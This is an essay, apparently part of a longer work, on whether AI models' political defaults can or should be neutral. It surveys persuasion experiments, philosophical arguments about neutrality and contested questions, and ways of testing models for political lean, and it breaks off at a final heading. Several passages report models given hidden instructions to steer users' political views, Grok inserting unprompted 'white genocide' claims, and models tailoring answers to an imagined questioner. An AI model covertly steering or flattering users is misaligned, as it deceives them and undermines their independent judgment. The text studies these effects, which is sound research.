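Models can change people's minds when instructed to. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, in which 19 models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 11.8 points toward its position on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group, and Grok 3 moved them 9.1 points. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), models were more persuasive than elite competitive debaters,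 including four world champions.

Hackenburg and his coauthors found that post-training affected a model's persuasiveness more than its size did. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness, slightly more than the gain they predicted from using a hundred times as much computing power. Developers control post-training, so they control much of a model's persuasive power. But the researchers also took a small model that anyone can download and raised its effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with an older GPT-4o. A political campaign could run that model on a laptop, but the campaign would still have to find people willing to talk to it, whereas OpenAI already has an audience of a billion. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, so a developer that trained its model to persuade by default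 would probably misinform people too.

A model can influence users who don't know it is taking sides. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 American Democrats and Republicans talked to GPT-3.5, which had hidden instructions to be liberal or conservative in some of the conversations. In one task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans. After talking to the liberal version, Republicans cut the share for public safety by 6.6 percentage points on average and raised the share for education by 5.0. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut the share for education by 5.7 points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Of the people who talked to a biased version, 54% recognized the bias. Their choices seemed to shift as much as those of the people who didn't recognize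 it, though the sample may have been too small to reveal a difference.

A model's bias can also influence people who never ask for its view. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about questions such as the death penalty, some with an autocomplete tool that the researchers had biased. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, those with the tool ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale, even if they accepted none of its suggestions. About three-quarters of the people with AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes a similar result for 2,004 people who saw mock search pages, some with slanted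 summaries at the top.

In all these experiments, researchers introduced the bias, either directly or through instructions. The results are good evidence of what a developer could do with a default if it tried, but much weaker evidence about an ordinary default that leans one way without any instruction to persuade.

An early study of that question took place before the 2024 US presidential election. For *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) recruited 935 registered voters. Of these, 695 exchanged five messages about Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's policies with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4, while the rest wrote down their own thoughts without a model. Among those who talked to a model, average support for Biden rose from 50.8% to 52.4%, and his lead in voting intentions grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The researchers hadn't told the models to favor Biden. However, Stray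 (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, points out that the researchers had told the models to include their "own subjective thoughts," so the study didn't quite test default behavior. Stray adds that a shift toward Biden doesn't prove bias, because good arguments ought to persuade people.

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use, history summaries, in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. They had 1,912 people read about a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968, either in text from Wikipedia or in summaries by GPT-4o. The default summaries, for which GPT-4o was given only the role of a historian and teacher, left readers 0.1 points more liberal on a five-point scale than Wikipedia did, a small effect of about 0.14 standard deviations. The difference was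 not statistically significant among liberal, moderate or conservative readers taken separately. Because Wikipedia may have a lean of its own, the study cannot measure how far either source is from neutral.

The most direct test found no sign that models move people toward their own political positions by default. Aldahoul and colleagues gave 1,523 Americans policy proposals on guns, immigration, policing and taxes, and assigned many of them a three-minute conversation with a model about each proposal. For every topic, the researchers used the models whose measured positions were the most liberal and the most conservative. When these models had no instruction to take a side, their estimated effect on movement toward the model's position was −0.2 percentage points. The estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had declared meaningful in advance. Instructing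 the models to argue for one side added 10.6 points.

Three minutes may be too short if a lean works slowly over many conversations. Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot and had people use it for four weeks, long enough to become familiar with it. They then divided 3,160 of these people into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's view of basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Opinions in that group moved by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the result by 21 percentage points and the secret campaign by about one, an estimate the researchers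 could not distinguish from zero.

The secret campaign had few chances to persuade people. Four in ten of its targets never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to bring it up more often. People who had more conversations about it were no more persuaded than people who had fewer. Real users seldom raise politics either. Velez and his coauthors cite Anthropic's finding that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections, concerned elections or voting, and about 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues more broadly.

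Some effects of deliberate persuasion last. Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In a side experiment on the eight-week study's platform, people discussed social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favorably. Their opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. The effect of passing mentions of basic income seems to have faded faster. It was 0.099 standard deviations among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, but 0.059 when the researchers extended the period to a week. These groups were not random, so the comparison is only suggestive. People may use an assistant for years, but none of these experiments followed anyone for that long.

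The persuasion premise is therefore well supported for models instructed to persuade but poorly supported for ordinary defaults. The evidence on instructed models is relevant because the conclusion is about developers that deliberately use their defaults to steer users. But the best test of deliberate steering in everyday use found an effect close to zero.

### Small effects, exits and older media

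Small effects can still matter when they all favor the same side. If two million voters in one state use the same assistant and it changes the votes of 1% of them, that is 20,000 people. Mor Naaman, a researcher on the autocomplete study, told Science News that this many people in Pennsylvania could flip an election. Ordinary campaigns also have small effects, but opposing campaigns partly cancel each other out, while no organized opponent is present in a conversation to counter an assistant's default.

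Nobody has shown that an ordinary default changes 1% of votes, which weakens this answer. Velez and colleagues accept that an effect of the size they measured could matter in a close election. But they expect smaller shifts in opinion on polarized issues than on basic income, which they chose because opinions about it should be easy to change.

Another reply is that users can switch. In the eight-week experiment, people with the steered chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and were 0.11 standard deviations less willing to keep using it. That is a real commercial cost, and ChatGPT's falling share shows that rivals can win users. During the experiment, though, people used the steered chatbot about as much as others used the ordinary one, and trusted it about as much. (The researchers paid them to keep using it.)

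Switching also puts pressure on a company only over leanings that users notice, and it accomplishes little if the next assistant leans the same way. A user who leaves still lives under laws that the remaining users' votes help to make. Someone who has never used ChatGPT may therefore have good reason to object to its answer about basic income if she opposes the policy.

Older media have long had comparable power. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate that the introduction of Fox News, the conservative American television channel, in 1996 shifted 3% to 8% of its viewers to vote Republican. Search engines can also influence people. In one experiment in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, participants used biased search results to research whether people are born gay or choose to be. The number who took the side the results favored rose 17.8%, from 135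 to 159. These effects are larger than the one Aldahoul's team found for models without instructions, so anyone who tolerates Fox News but not a partisan ChatGPT needs a reason other than the size of the effect.

One difference between Fox and ChatGPT is that many Fox viewers choose the channel knowing its politics, and they can watch a rival with different politics. People mostly open ChatGPT for help with something other than politics, and they may have heard its developer promise objectivity. This difference supports a rule against hidden partisanship better than it supports a rule against all partisanship.

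An AI model may even be less biased than the newspaper it replaces. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) compares summaries with the original articles and finds less political bias in the summaries overall. On some topics, however, the summaries shifted more often in one direction. Among neutral articles on immigration, 10% received a left-leaning summary and 2% a right-leaning one. A reader of one partisan paper might still get a fairer account from the summary. The effect on the public as a whole is less clear, because opposing newspapers partly offset each other, while readers of AI summaries would all get the same remaining bias.

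### Power that nobody uses

The philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom supports a version of the argument that doesn't depend on measured effects. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit describes freedom as non-domination. One person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, meaning at their own discretion and without having to respect the other's interests or opinions. His usual example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give an unwelcome order, but the slave is still unfree because this depends on the master's continued goodwill. Pettit counts force, threats and manipulation as interference, and manipulation includes deceptively shaping people's beliefs.

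Applied to AI, the argument is that a developer can covertly steer its users' political beliefs, and nobody outside the company can reliably stop it. Users then depend on the developer's goodwill, which is objectionable even if the developer has never steered anyone, or has steered people only toward the truth. Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Everyone could see that something had gone wrong, but a defender of the non-domination argument would be as worried by a subtler change that nobody noticed, and by the fact that users had no say over either.

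This version leads to a different conclusion, because a developer that voluntarily keeps its opinions out of the default is still in the position of the kind master. OpenAI's promise never to use system messages to compromise objectivity in its own products doesn't remove its ability to do so. Reducing domination would require giving outsiders some control, such as the right to inspect a model and publish what they find, or a say in the rules that the company could not overrule. On this view, a company that openly defends its opinions and submits to such checks might dominate its users less than a neutral company that doesn't submit to them.

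Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend the rival view of freedom as the absence of interference, object that power reduces freedom only to the extent that its holder is likely to use it. If OpenAI almost certainly won't campaign for basic income through ChatGPT, its ability to do so takes very little freedom from users. Pettit's supporters would answer that people should not have to rely on predictions about how a company's future owners and staff will act.

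The power may also be too slight to matter much. Domination comes in degrees, and an ability to move opinions by 0.034 standard deviations in eight weeks is far weaker than a master's power over a slave. But that estimate is probably not an upper limit. Velez's team kept its instructions mild to avoid detection and used only the system prompt, while a developer could also retrain the model or change the sources it draws on.

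If someone outside the company has to check it, the obvious candidate is the government, which may be the greater danger. It has police and courts, and people can't switch governments as easily as they can switch AI models. An official who can forbid bias in AI models can also decide what counts as bias. US federal rules already set conditions on the political neutrality of models that agencies buy. In the earlier formula, a government that imposed one official view on every developer would set r at 1. The average lean would then have a standard deviation of s regardless of the number of developers, because their leans would no longer cancel out.

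Voters can remove a government, whereas according to premise 4 they cannot remove a developer. But a government that decided what every assistant said about its record would have power over the voters who were supposed to judge it. Pettit recognizes this danger. He distinguishes domination by private parties from domination by the state, and he wants citizens to control the state's power too.

A law can let outsiders check developers without letting officials choose a chatbot's answers. Velez and colleagues observe that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot tells people. Independent auditors could therefore look for it by asking the same questions repeatedly and checking whether the answers change. Legislators could require developers to give several competing auditors access and let them publish their results, while OpenAI would still decide how ChatGPT answers a question about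 basic income.

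## Whether any default can be neutral

To judge whether ChatGPT's answer about basic income is biased, an auditor needs some idea of what an unbiased answer would be. Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favoring some political viewpoints over others, and they argue that perfect neutrality is impossible because a model favors somebody whatever it does. For example, a moderate answer favors moderates, and a refusal favors whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality, they argue, depends on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone accepts. They also say that nobody can fully verify neutrality, because motives are hidden and consequences uncertain, and that the people who select training text and rate answers have biases.

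These points would support different conclusions. If moderation and silence both favor someone, perfect neutrality is impossible in principle. The difficulty of verifying neutrality shows at most that people couldn't be sure a model was neutral even if it was, and biased training shows at most that developers don't yet know how to build a neutral model.

No model can be neutral between a movement that wants the state to punish heresy and that movement's opponents, because the movement loses something whenever a model gives heretics a fair hearing. But most people who ask for neutral models want neutrality between parties that accept each other's right to compete, much as Rawls required political principles to be acceptable to all reasonable citizens rather than to all citizens.

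### The political center

Suppose three camps want top rates of income tax of 20%, 45% and 70%. A model that recommends 45% takes the middle camp's position. No other rate is equally far from all three either, because only 32.5% is midway between 20% and 45%, and only 57.5% is midway between 45% and 70%. Fisher and colleagues cite a related argument that no policy can be equidistant from differing preferences.

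A model doesn't have to recommend a rate, though. It can describe all three proposals and the reasons for each without saying which is best. Discussing a question without giving a view on it is called reticence. This differs from taking the middle position, because a reticent model doesn't endorse any rate.

A reticent model, which describes proposals without endorsing any, still needs a list of proposals to describe. Some people want to abolish income tax and others want a top rate of 95%. If the model describes only rates from 0% to 50%, then 20% looks moderate, and if it describes only rates from 40% to 95%, then 20% doesn't appear at all. The center depends on which proposals are included, so a model that splits the difference isn't neutral. That argument doesn't rule out neutrality for a reticent model, but someone still has to choose which proposals it describes.

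### What nobody can measure exactly

No number of tosses can prove that a coin is perfectly fair. If 1,000 tosses give 500 heads, a statistician can say with 95% confidence that the chance of heads is between about 47% and 53%. Narrowing that range to between 49% and 51% takes about 10,000 tosses. The coin may still be perfectly fair, and a chance between 49% and 51% is fair enough for most purposes.

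Researchers can estimate limits on a default's effects in the same way, as Aldahoul's team did when it ruled out an effect of the size it had declared meaningful in advance. Intent is harder for outsiders to establish, but rating instructions, drafts and internal messages are evidence of it, and courts often infer intent from such material. This part of the argument also considers only intent and consequences, leaving out equivalent treatment, the standard Patten prefers. An auditor can check whether a model applies the same standard of evidence to left-wing and right-wing claims without knowing anyone's motives or measuring effects on readers.

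Fisher and colleagues point out that because models choose their words partly at random, a model could be neutral on average and still partial in a particular conversation. In a similar example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a user insists that the model pick a side in a debate, and in the approved reply the model flips an imaginary coin that lands on yes. If the coin is fair, half of the users who insist get a yes and half get a no. This can satisfy someone worried about a developer's influence over a whole electorate, since the answers cancel out, but not someone who thinks each user deserves an impartial answer.

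### Values in the materials

*Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a Stanford HAI policy brief by several of the same researchers, points out that people make countless decisions when designing a model, and any of them can introduce bias. It concludes that nobody can build a model without biased human input.

That is probably true, but engineers can correct for biased input. For example, if the raters preferred the answer tilting toward higher taxes by 55 to 45, the engineers could reweight the ratings so that supporters and opponents of higher taxes counted equally, and the lean might disappear.

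Before engineers correct a lean in the ratings, they have to decide that it is an error. Perhaps the 55 raters preferred the answer because it was more accurate. If the question were whether vaccines cause autism, no sensible engineer would reweight the ratings so that believers and disbelievers counted equally. Correcting a bias therefore requires first judging which questions should get balanced answers, and the data can't settle that.

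### Silence

OpenAI agrees with Fisher and colleagues that refusing to answer isn't neutral. Its 2025 Spec calls refusing to discuss a polarizing topic "itself a form of agenda," because refusal implicitly endorses the status quo. One of its examples is a user who asks about Tiananmen Square. A model that changes the subject helps the Chinese government, which censors discussion of the 1989 massacre. Fisher and colleagues give the example of members of a minority group who ask about their rights and get no answer.

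In both cases the model withholds facts, which is different from withholding a verdict. When ChatGPT sets out the arguments on both sides of euthanasia without giving a verdict, it favors existing law only if every failure to help the weaker side counts as helping the stronger. Counting it that way again demands neutrality of effect, which is a poor standard for a source of information.

Silence is harder to defend as neutral when the user hasn't asked a moral question. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* notes that users can get help starting a tobacco company without any unprompted ethical questions, and it criticizes OpenAI for implying that a model can supply "important context" without entering the controversy. The same problem often comes up with food. When a user asks for a chicken recipe, giving only the recipe treats eating chicken as ordinary, while adding a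 paragraph about slaughterhouses treats it as a moral problem. Vegans and farmers could both object to a compromise of one tactful sentence. A balanced overview of the debate wouldn't solve the problem either, because the user only wanted a recipe.

### Some default has to exist

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a more general argument of this kind in *Nudge* (2008). They describe a manager who arranges the food in a school cafeteria. Children take more of whatever is easy to see and reach, so the arrangement affects what they eat. The manager can't avoid influencing them, because the food has to go somewhere. Thaler and Sunstein call anyone in this position a choice architect.

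A developer is a choice architect too. OpenAI's sample answer about taxing the wealthy gives the case for higher taxes before the case against. If the order affects readers, reversing it would only change the direction of the influence.

A model has to have some default, but its developer doesn't have to choose one based on its own opinion about, say, taxes. Similarly, a cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level, but she doesn't have to choose a brand she owns shares in, and she could shuffle the dishes every morning. A model could likewise open with the case against higher taxes in half of all conversations and the case for them in the other half. It could also ask whether the user wants, for example, an overview or the best case for one side, although asking is itself a default and would annoy people who expected an answer.

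Thaler and Sunstein advise choice architects to help people do better by their own standards. This works fairly well for pensions, where many employees want to save but keep putting it off, so employers can enroll them automatically and let them opt out. It doesn't help with politically contested questions such as the wealth tax, because a socialist and a libertarian would, by their own standards, do better with opposite answers.

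### Deciding which questions are contested

Most of these difficulties stem from having to decide which questions deserve neutral treatment. Someone has to make that decision before a developer can balance an answer, correct a model's lean or choose which views to list.

Under OpenAI's objectivity rule, its models should emphasize the position with the strongest scientific support on factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat. On moral questions such as euthanasia, they should generally give relevant context, including laws, social norms and the views of different cultures, "without taking a stance." The exception is "fundamental human rights violations" such as slavery and genocide, which the models should clearly call wrong.

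Many opponents of abortion think it violates a child's right to life, and many supporters think that banning it violates a woman's rights over her own body. Both groups would class abortion with slavery, as a question on which the model should take a side, but they would want opposite verdicts. A developer that treats abortion as an ordinary moral question disagrees with both groups about what kind of question it is. OpenAI partly acknowledges this when it warns that its rule may be controversial because the model may stay neutral on matters that some people consider morally wrong.

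A rule that the model take no stance on disputed matters can't settle which matters are disputed. People disagree, for example, about whether abortion is a contested question. Under the rule, the model should take no stance on that either, but it still has to respond to the user in one way or another. Applying the rule to each further disagreement raises the same problem, so somebody has to decide which questions the model will treat as contested.

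OpenAI's own examples show that it has decided which questions call for a balanced answer. If a user asks whether it is better to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder, the model should present both options fairly, and OpenAI marks an answer that calls adoption the better choice as a violation. If a user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day, the model should answer "Absolutely!", and OpenAI marks an answer that dwells on the nation's unfinished work for marginalized groups as a violation. Both decisions are defensible (OpenAI describes the second user as someone asking for reassurance), but an animal rights campaigner might reasonably have decided the first differently, and a Native American activist the second.

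Under the same rule, the model should answer plainly where there is "no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective." OpenAI's example is whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, which no one needs guidance to answer. Mowshowitz has a similar complaint about many of the new examples in the October 2026 version of the Spec. He says their answers are overdetermined, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases.

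That version doesn't seem to have changed the substance of the rule. OpenAI kept objectivity as a strong default, and Constantin mentions no change to the exception for human rights. OpenAI's notes on the intervening updates, in December 2025 and August 2026, don't list a change to the rule either. The August update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which depends on the same decision, because a model can correct someone who asks why vaccines cause autism only if its developer regards the matter as settled.

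### Three criteria and five questions

Long before AI developers faced this problem, teachers had to decide which questions to teach as settled and which to present as open. Philosophers of education have proposed criteria for deciding.

One criterion is that a question is contested if people disagree about it. The British philosopher Robert Dearden rejected this in *Controversial Issues and the Curriculum* (1981), because a small group that ignored all the evidence could then make even the shape of the Earth controversial. A stricter criterion counts only disagreement among informed people. Dearden himself proposed that a matter is controversial when people can hold contrary views about it without being contrary to reason. Michael Hand defended this proposal, known as the epistemic criterion, in *What Should We Teach as Controversial?* (2008). He argued that education should teach people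 to believe things on the strength of evidence and argument, and that a teacher who presents a settled matter as open does the opposite.

The table applies the criteria to five questions.

| Question | Do people disagree? | Do informed people disagree? | Are contrary views each reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should slavery be legal? | Hardly anyone now, but many did in 1850 | Not now, but they did in 1850 | No, and they weren't in 1850 |
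| Should euthanasia be legal? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Are routine childhood vaccines safe? | Yes | Very few | No |
| Is it wrong to eat meat? | Yes, but opponents are a small minority in most countries | Yes, and quite evenly among philosophers | Probably, though less clearly for factory farming |
| Does Kashmir belong to India or Pakistan? | Yes worldwide, hardly at all within either country | Yes, often along national lines | Yes on the rightful claim, no on who controls which part |

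All three criteria give the same result for euthanasia, which makes it a safe example for OpenAI to use. They also give the same result for slavery today, but they would not have in 1850, when American senators, judges and clergymen publicly defended it. A chatbot built on either of the first two criteria would then have offered a balanced overview of slavery, and only the epistemic criterion explains why that would have been a mistake even at the time. That criterion should also make developers nervous about questions on which informed people now agree.

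Vaccine safety shows most clearly how the criteria differ. It is contested if the test is how many people disagree, but not under either of the other two criteria. The middle criterion, which looks at disagreement among informed people, has a weakness because somebody must decide who is informed. If holding a senior post in a health agency is enough, a government could make vaccine safety count as contested by appointing skeptics.

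The ethics of eating meat shows how hard it is to decide how many people must disagree before a model treats a question as contested. In a country where one person in twenty is vegetarian, any threshold low enough to include eating meat would also include every conspiracy theory that one person in twenty believes. Philosophers are much more evenly divided than the public. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers found that roughly half of the academic philosophers who answered accepted eating meat, while most of the others rejected it.

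With Kashmir, the result depends on whose disagreement counts. An Indian company that surveyed Indians and a Pakistani company that surveyed Pakistanis would each find the matter nearly settled, but with opposite answers. Under OpenAI's 2025 Spec, ChatGPT should not give up its objectivity to suit a particular country, except to comply with the law. A national law on how to describe a border could therefore lead ChatGPT to present that border as settled in one country and disputed everywhere else.

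OpenAI's rule mixes the criteria. The phrase "valid opposing perspective" is close to Dearden's criterion, and it gives sensible results on slavery and vaccines. But when a question has several sides, the model should give each attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support," and these two measures can conflict. If 95% of the public accepts eating meat, a 400-word answer in proportion to public acceptance would have 380 words in favor and 20 against. An answer in proportion to the division among philosophers would have about 200 of each. OpenAI doesn't specify how to weigh acceptance against evidential support.

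*On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a discussion of the Spec's first version on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that popular opinion seems to determine both what gets attention and what counts as true. A contributor suggests that models should instead separate empirical claims from value judgments and point out where values conflict. This would improve many answers. For example, a model could say that vaccines are safe, and that whether the state should require them depends partly on how much weight someone gives to bodily freedom. The approach works less well when people disagree about whether a question is one of fact or value. Whether a fetus is a person seems like a question of fact to some people and of value to others, and the model has to treat it as one or the other.

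The three criteria involve an uncomfortable trade-off, because the one with the best results also gives the developer the most discretion. A pollster can find out whether people disagree about vaccines without having an opinion on them. But deciding whether both views are reasonable requires someone to assess the arguments, and at an AI company that person brings the opinions that neutrality was supposed to keep out. Hand was writing about teachers, who answer to schools, parents and elected authorities when they judge wrongly.

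### What impossibility leaves open

So somebody has to decide what counts as contested, and there is no neutral method for deciding. This is the part of the impossibility argument that is correct, but people draw two conclusions from it that don't follow.

Every default is somewhat partial, but some are much more partial than others. Fisher and colleagues therefore reject the view that all defaults are equally partial and a developer may as well choose the one it likes. They quote Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree." OpenAI's two-sided sample answer about taxing the wealthy is more neutral, on any plausible standard, than ChatGPT's early one-word "Support." Stanford HAI's researchers compared ten models and found more political bias overall in the open-source ones, which would make no sense if all defaults were equally partial.

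Not every pair of defaults can be ranked in this way. A refusal and a slightly slanted overview are partial in different respects, and someone who cares most about information will prefer the overview. Stray, who considers the concept of objectivity too incoherent to be useful, proposes a standard that would settle some of these cases. As many people as possible on each side of a controversy should agree that an answer fairly includes their perspective, and the same percentage of each side should approve. An answer that 60% of both sides call fair is then better than one that 30% of both sides call fair, and this comparison doesn't require locating a political center. However, someone must first identify the controversy and its sides. An answer about vaccines would also probably have to be inaccurate to win equal approval from vaccine skeptics.

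The values left in a default also do not have to be the developer's own. The developer has to select them, but it can select values its staff do not share, just as a judge can apply a law she would have voted against. For example, an employee who strongly favors legal euthanasia can still classify it as contested.

The values can also come from outside the company. For example, OpenAI's exception for fundamental human rights could follow the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1948. The model would then condemn slavery, which the Declaration prohibits, and defend the right to change one's religion, which several governments reject. The result would not be neutral, but the company's staff would not have written the list of rights and could not drop a right merely because they disagreed with it.

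OpenAI seems to want some distance of this kind. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company says it does not train models to decide which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, because that would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level." Under its rule on objectivity, it still adjudicates at a narrower level whenever someone there decides that a question is open or closed. Choosing an outside standard would also be the company's decision. Even so, a company that commits to such a standard in advance will sometimes have to accept answers it dislikes, which is a fair test of whether the values are its own.

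### A choice that should be visible

Someone could accept all of this and still think that approximate neutrality is a bad aim, because the closer a default comes to looking neutral, the harder it is to see the values that remain. A reader who is told that euthanasia should be legal can recognize the opinion and argue with it. If she gets four even-handed paragraphs instead, she has no sign that somebody judged the question to be open and chose which arguments to include. If the developer also calls the result objective, readers will trust those judgments more than they should. On this view, an openly opinionated model is more honest because readers can see what its opinions are.

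The objection is right about the word "objective," and right that deciding which questions count as contested can influence people more than stating an opinion. People can still dispute a model's argument for a wealth tax, but a model that treats a question as settled discourages them from asking it, and few of them will notice.

The argument is weaker as a case against approximating neutrality. Making a bias visible doesn't make it harmless. In the experiment with a slanted GPT-3.5, people who noticed the slant seemed to shift their views as much as those who didn't. An opinionated model doesn't reveal the decision about contested questions either, because its developer still has to choose which opinions to give it and which subjects to leave alone. A developer can also keep answers balanced and show how it decided that balance was appropriate. OpenAI does some of this by publishing its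 rule and examples. It could also publish a list of several hundred disputed questions, with the category it assigned to each and its reasons. Users could then look up abortion, Kashmir and the chicken recipe, and tell the company where they think it went wrong.

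## How tests detect a lean

A developer's published rules show what it intends, but its models may behave differently. To find out whether a model leans, researchers give it a task, score what it writes, and compare the score with some standard of what an unbiased model would write. Their choices at each step affect the result so much that two careful tests of one company's models can seem to contradict each other.

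### Political quizzes

The oldest method is to give a model a quiz meant for people. The Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire, has 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people." Respondents can agree or disagree, strongly or not, but can't choose a neutral answer. The website then places them on two scales, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian.

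Nearly all early tests placed models left of center. David Rozado gave ChatGPT 15 quizzes of this kind, and 14 put it on the left. *POW* (Azzopardi and Moshfeghi, 2025) reports that he tested 24 models in 2024 and found 23 of them left of center.

Santurkar and colleagues (2023) used poll questions instead, to compare models with real people. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) describe and reuse their method in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*. Suppose 80% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans favor a policy, and a model favors it every time. To match the model, 20% of the Democrats would have to change their answers, compared with 70% of the Republicans, so the model is closer to the Democrats on that question. When a question has several ordered options, the measure also counts how far each answer has to move. Santurkar's team found that leading models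 resembled educated, liberal Americans more than the overall American public.

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, showed how fragile the quiz results were. Ten of 12 earlier studies that used the Political Compass had pushed the model to choose one of the options. Without that pressure, three of the four GPT models Röttger's team tested never chose an option, and the fourth did so once. The team then read 100 answers that didn't fit the options, drawn from ten models. The model argued both sides in 63 of them and one side in 22. Many of these models, then, discussed the proposition by default without picking an answer, and earlier researchers had overridden the default behavior they were trying to measure.

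Small changes in wording also affected the results. Röttger and colleagues put the propositions to GPT-3.5 with ten versions of the opening question. It agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when they asked for its "thoughts," but disagreed when they asked for its "view." Its answers switched between agreement and disagreement on 23 of the 62 propositions. Its position on the chart moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. But every version placed GPT-3.5 in the left-libertarian quarter, so the quiz showed the direction of the lean much more reliably than its size. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* also found that phrasing can move the scores significantly, while standard text-generation settings hardly affect them.

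More recent models are harder to quiz. For Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers gave seven chatbots two quizzes and reminded each one up to five times that it had to pick an option. Gemini kept refusing. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused, and when it answered, it sometimes added that its choice was arbitrary. On the Political Compass, Grok had moved to the right since earlier tests, but Pew's quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal."

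Azzopardi and Moshfeghi avoided the forced choice by having models write a short essay on each proposition. Another model then rated how much each essay agreed with the proposition. Most models still came out economically left and socially liberal, so forced answers alone do not explain the early results. But how far they leaned varied widely, even among models from the same company. On scales from −10 to 10, GPT-4o scored −0.4 on economic questions and −3.2 on social ones, while GPT-5-mini scored −6.2 and −6.3.

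A model's position on a political quiz may also be a poor predictor of how it does other work. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, 2026) found no significant relationship between models' positions on such tests and their errors when classifying politically biased text.

### The politics of the person asking

Törnberg and Schimmel suspected that models' answers also depended on who seemed to have written the questions. They gave six models the 500 poll questions that most divided Democrats from Republicans. With no introduction, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions. When the researchers added "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question," the share fell to between 14% and 43%. When they introduced the asker as a progressive Democrat, the share was between 85% and 93%.

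The researchers also asked the models which answer the questioner wanted to hear. Even when the questioner wasn't introduced, the models named the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time. When asked to describe the questioner, they nearly always described a researcher, pollster or academic. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that tests of political bias partly measure how models accommodate an examiner they imagine to be left-leaning.

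The shift is large, but it has more than one possible explanation. A left-leaning model that tended to agree with people would behave in much the same way, because it would have to move far to agree with a Republican and hardly at all to agree with a Democrat. A model could also read the sentence about the conservative Republican as a request to answer like one. Whatever the cause, the result is awkward for OpenAI. Under its rule, a user who mentions being a union organizer should get the same balanced answer as anyone else, yet GPT-5 was one of the two models that shifted most.

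### Slant as readers see it

Most users see a chatbot's answers but never its quiz score, so three political scientists, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, asked Americans to judge the answers. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that they put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. More than 10,000 people compared the answers without knowing which model had written them.

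One question was whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba favored abolition, on the grounds that it promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable. The answer didn't mention victims' families or the possibility that executions deter murder, and readers judged it left-leaning. They judged nearly all the models left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. They saw four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's. Their average ratings for the models from Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek were close enough to neutral that the difference could be due to chance.

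Both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant, though Republicans saw a stronger one. That agreement makes it harder to dismiss the result as conservatives mistaking the center for the left. It doesn't rule out a mistake that both parties share, such as assuming that any statement Democrats often make is partisan, even if it is true.

The researchers also tried telling the models to be neutral. With this instruction, a Google model produced strong arguments on both sides of the death penalty and included the fact that the states remain divided. Readers found such answers better and less biased, and trusted them more. The perceived slant fell especially among Republicans, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). A lean that shrinks after one added instruction can't be very deeply fixed in a model. But the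 neutral answers also contained more words such as "balance" and "complex," so part of the improvement may be in tone, since a model could use those words and still leave out one side's best argument.

Hall accepts that readers' perceptions are an imperfect measure, because readers may see an inaccurate answer as neutral or an accurate one as biased. Stray's standard of equal approval from both sides has the same weakness.

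### OpenAI's own test

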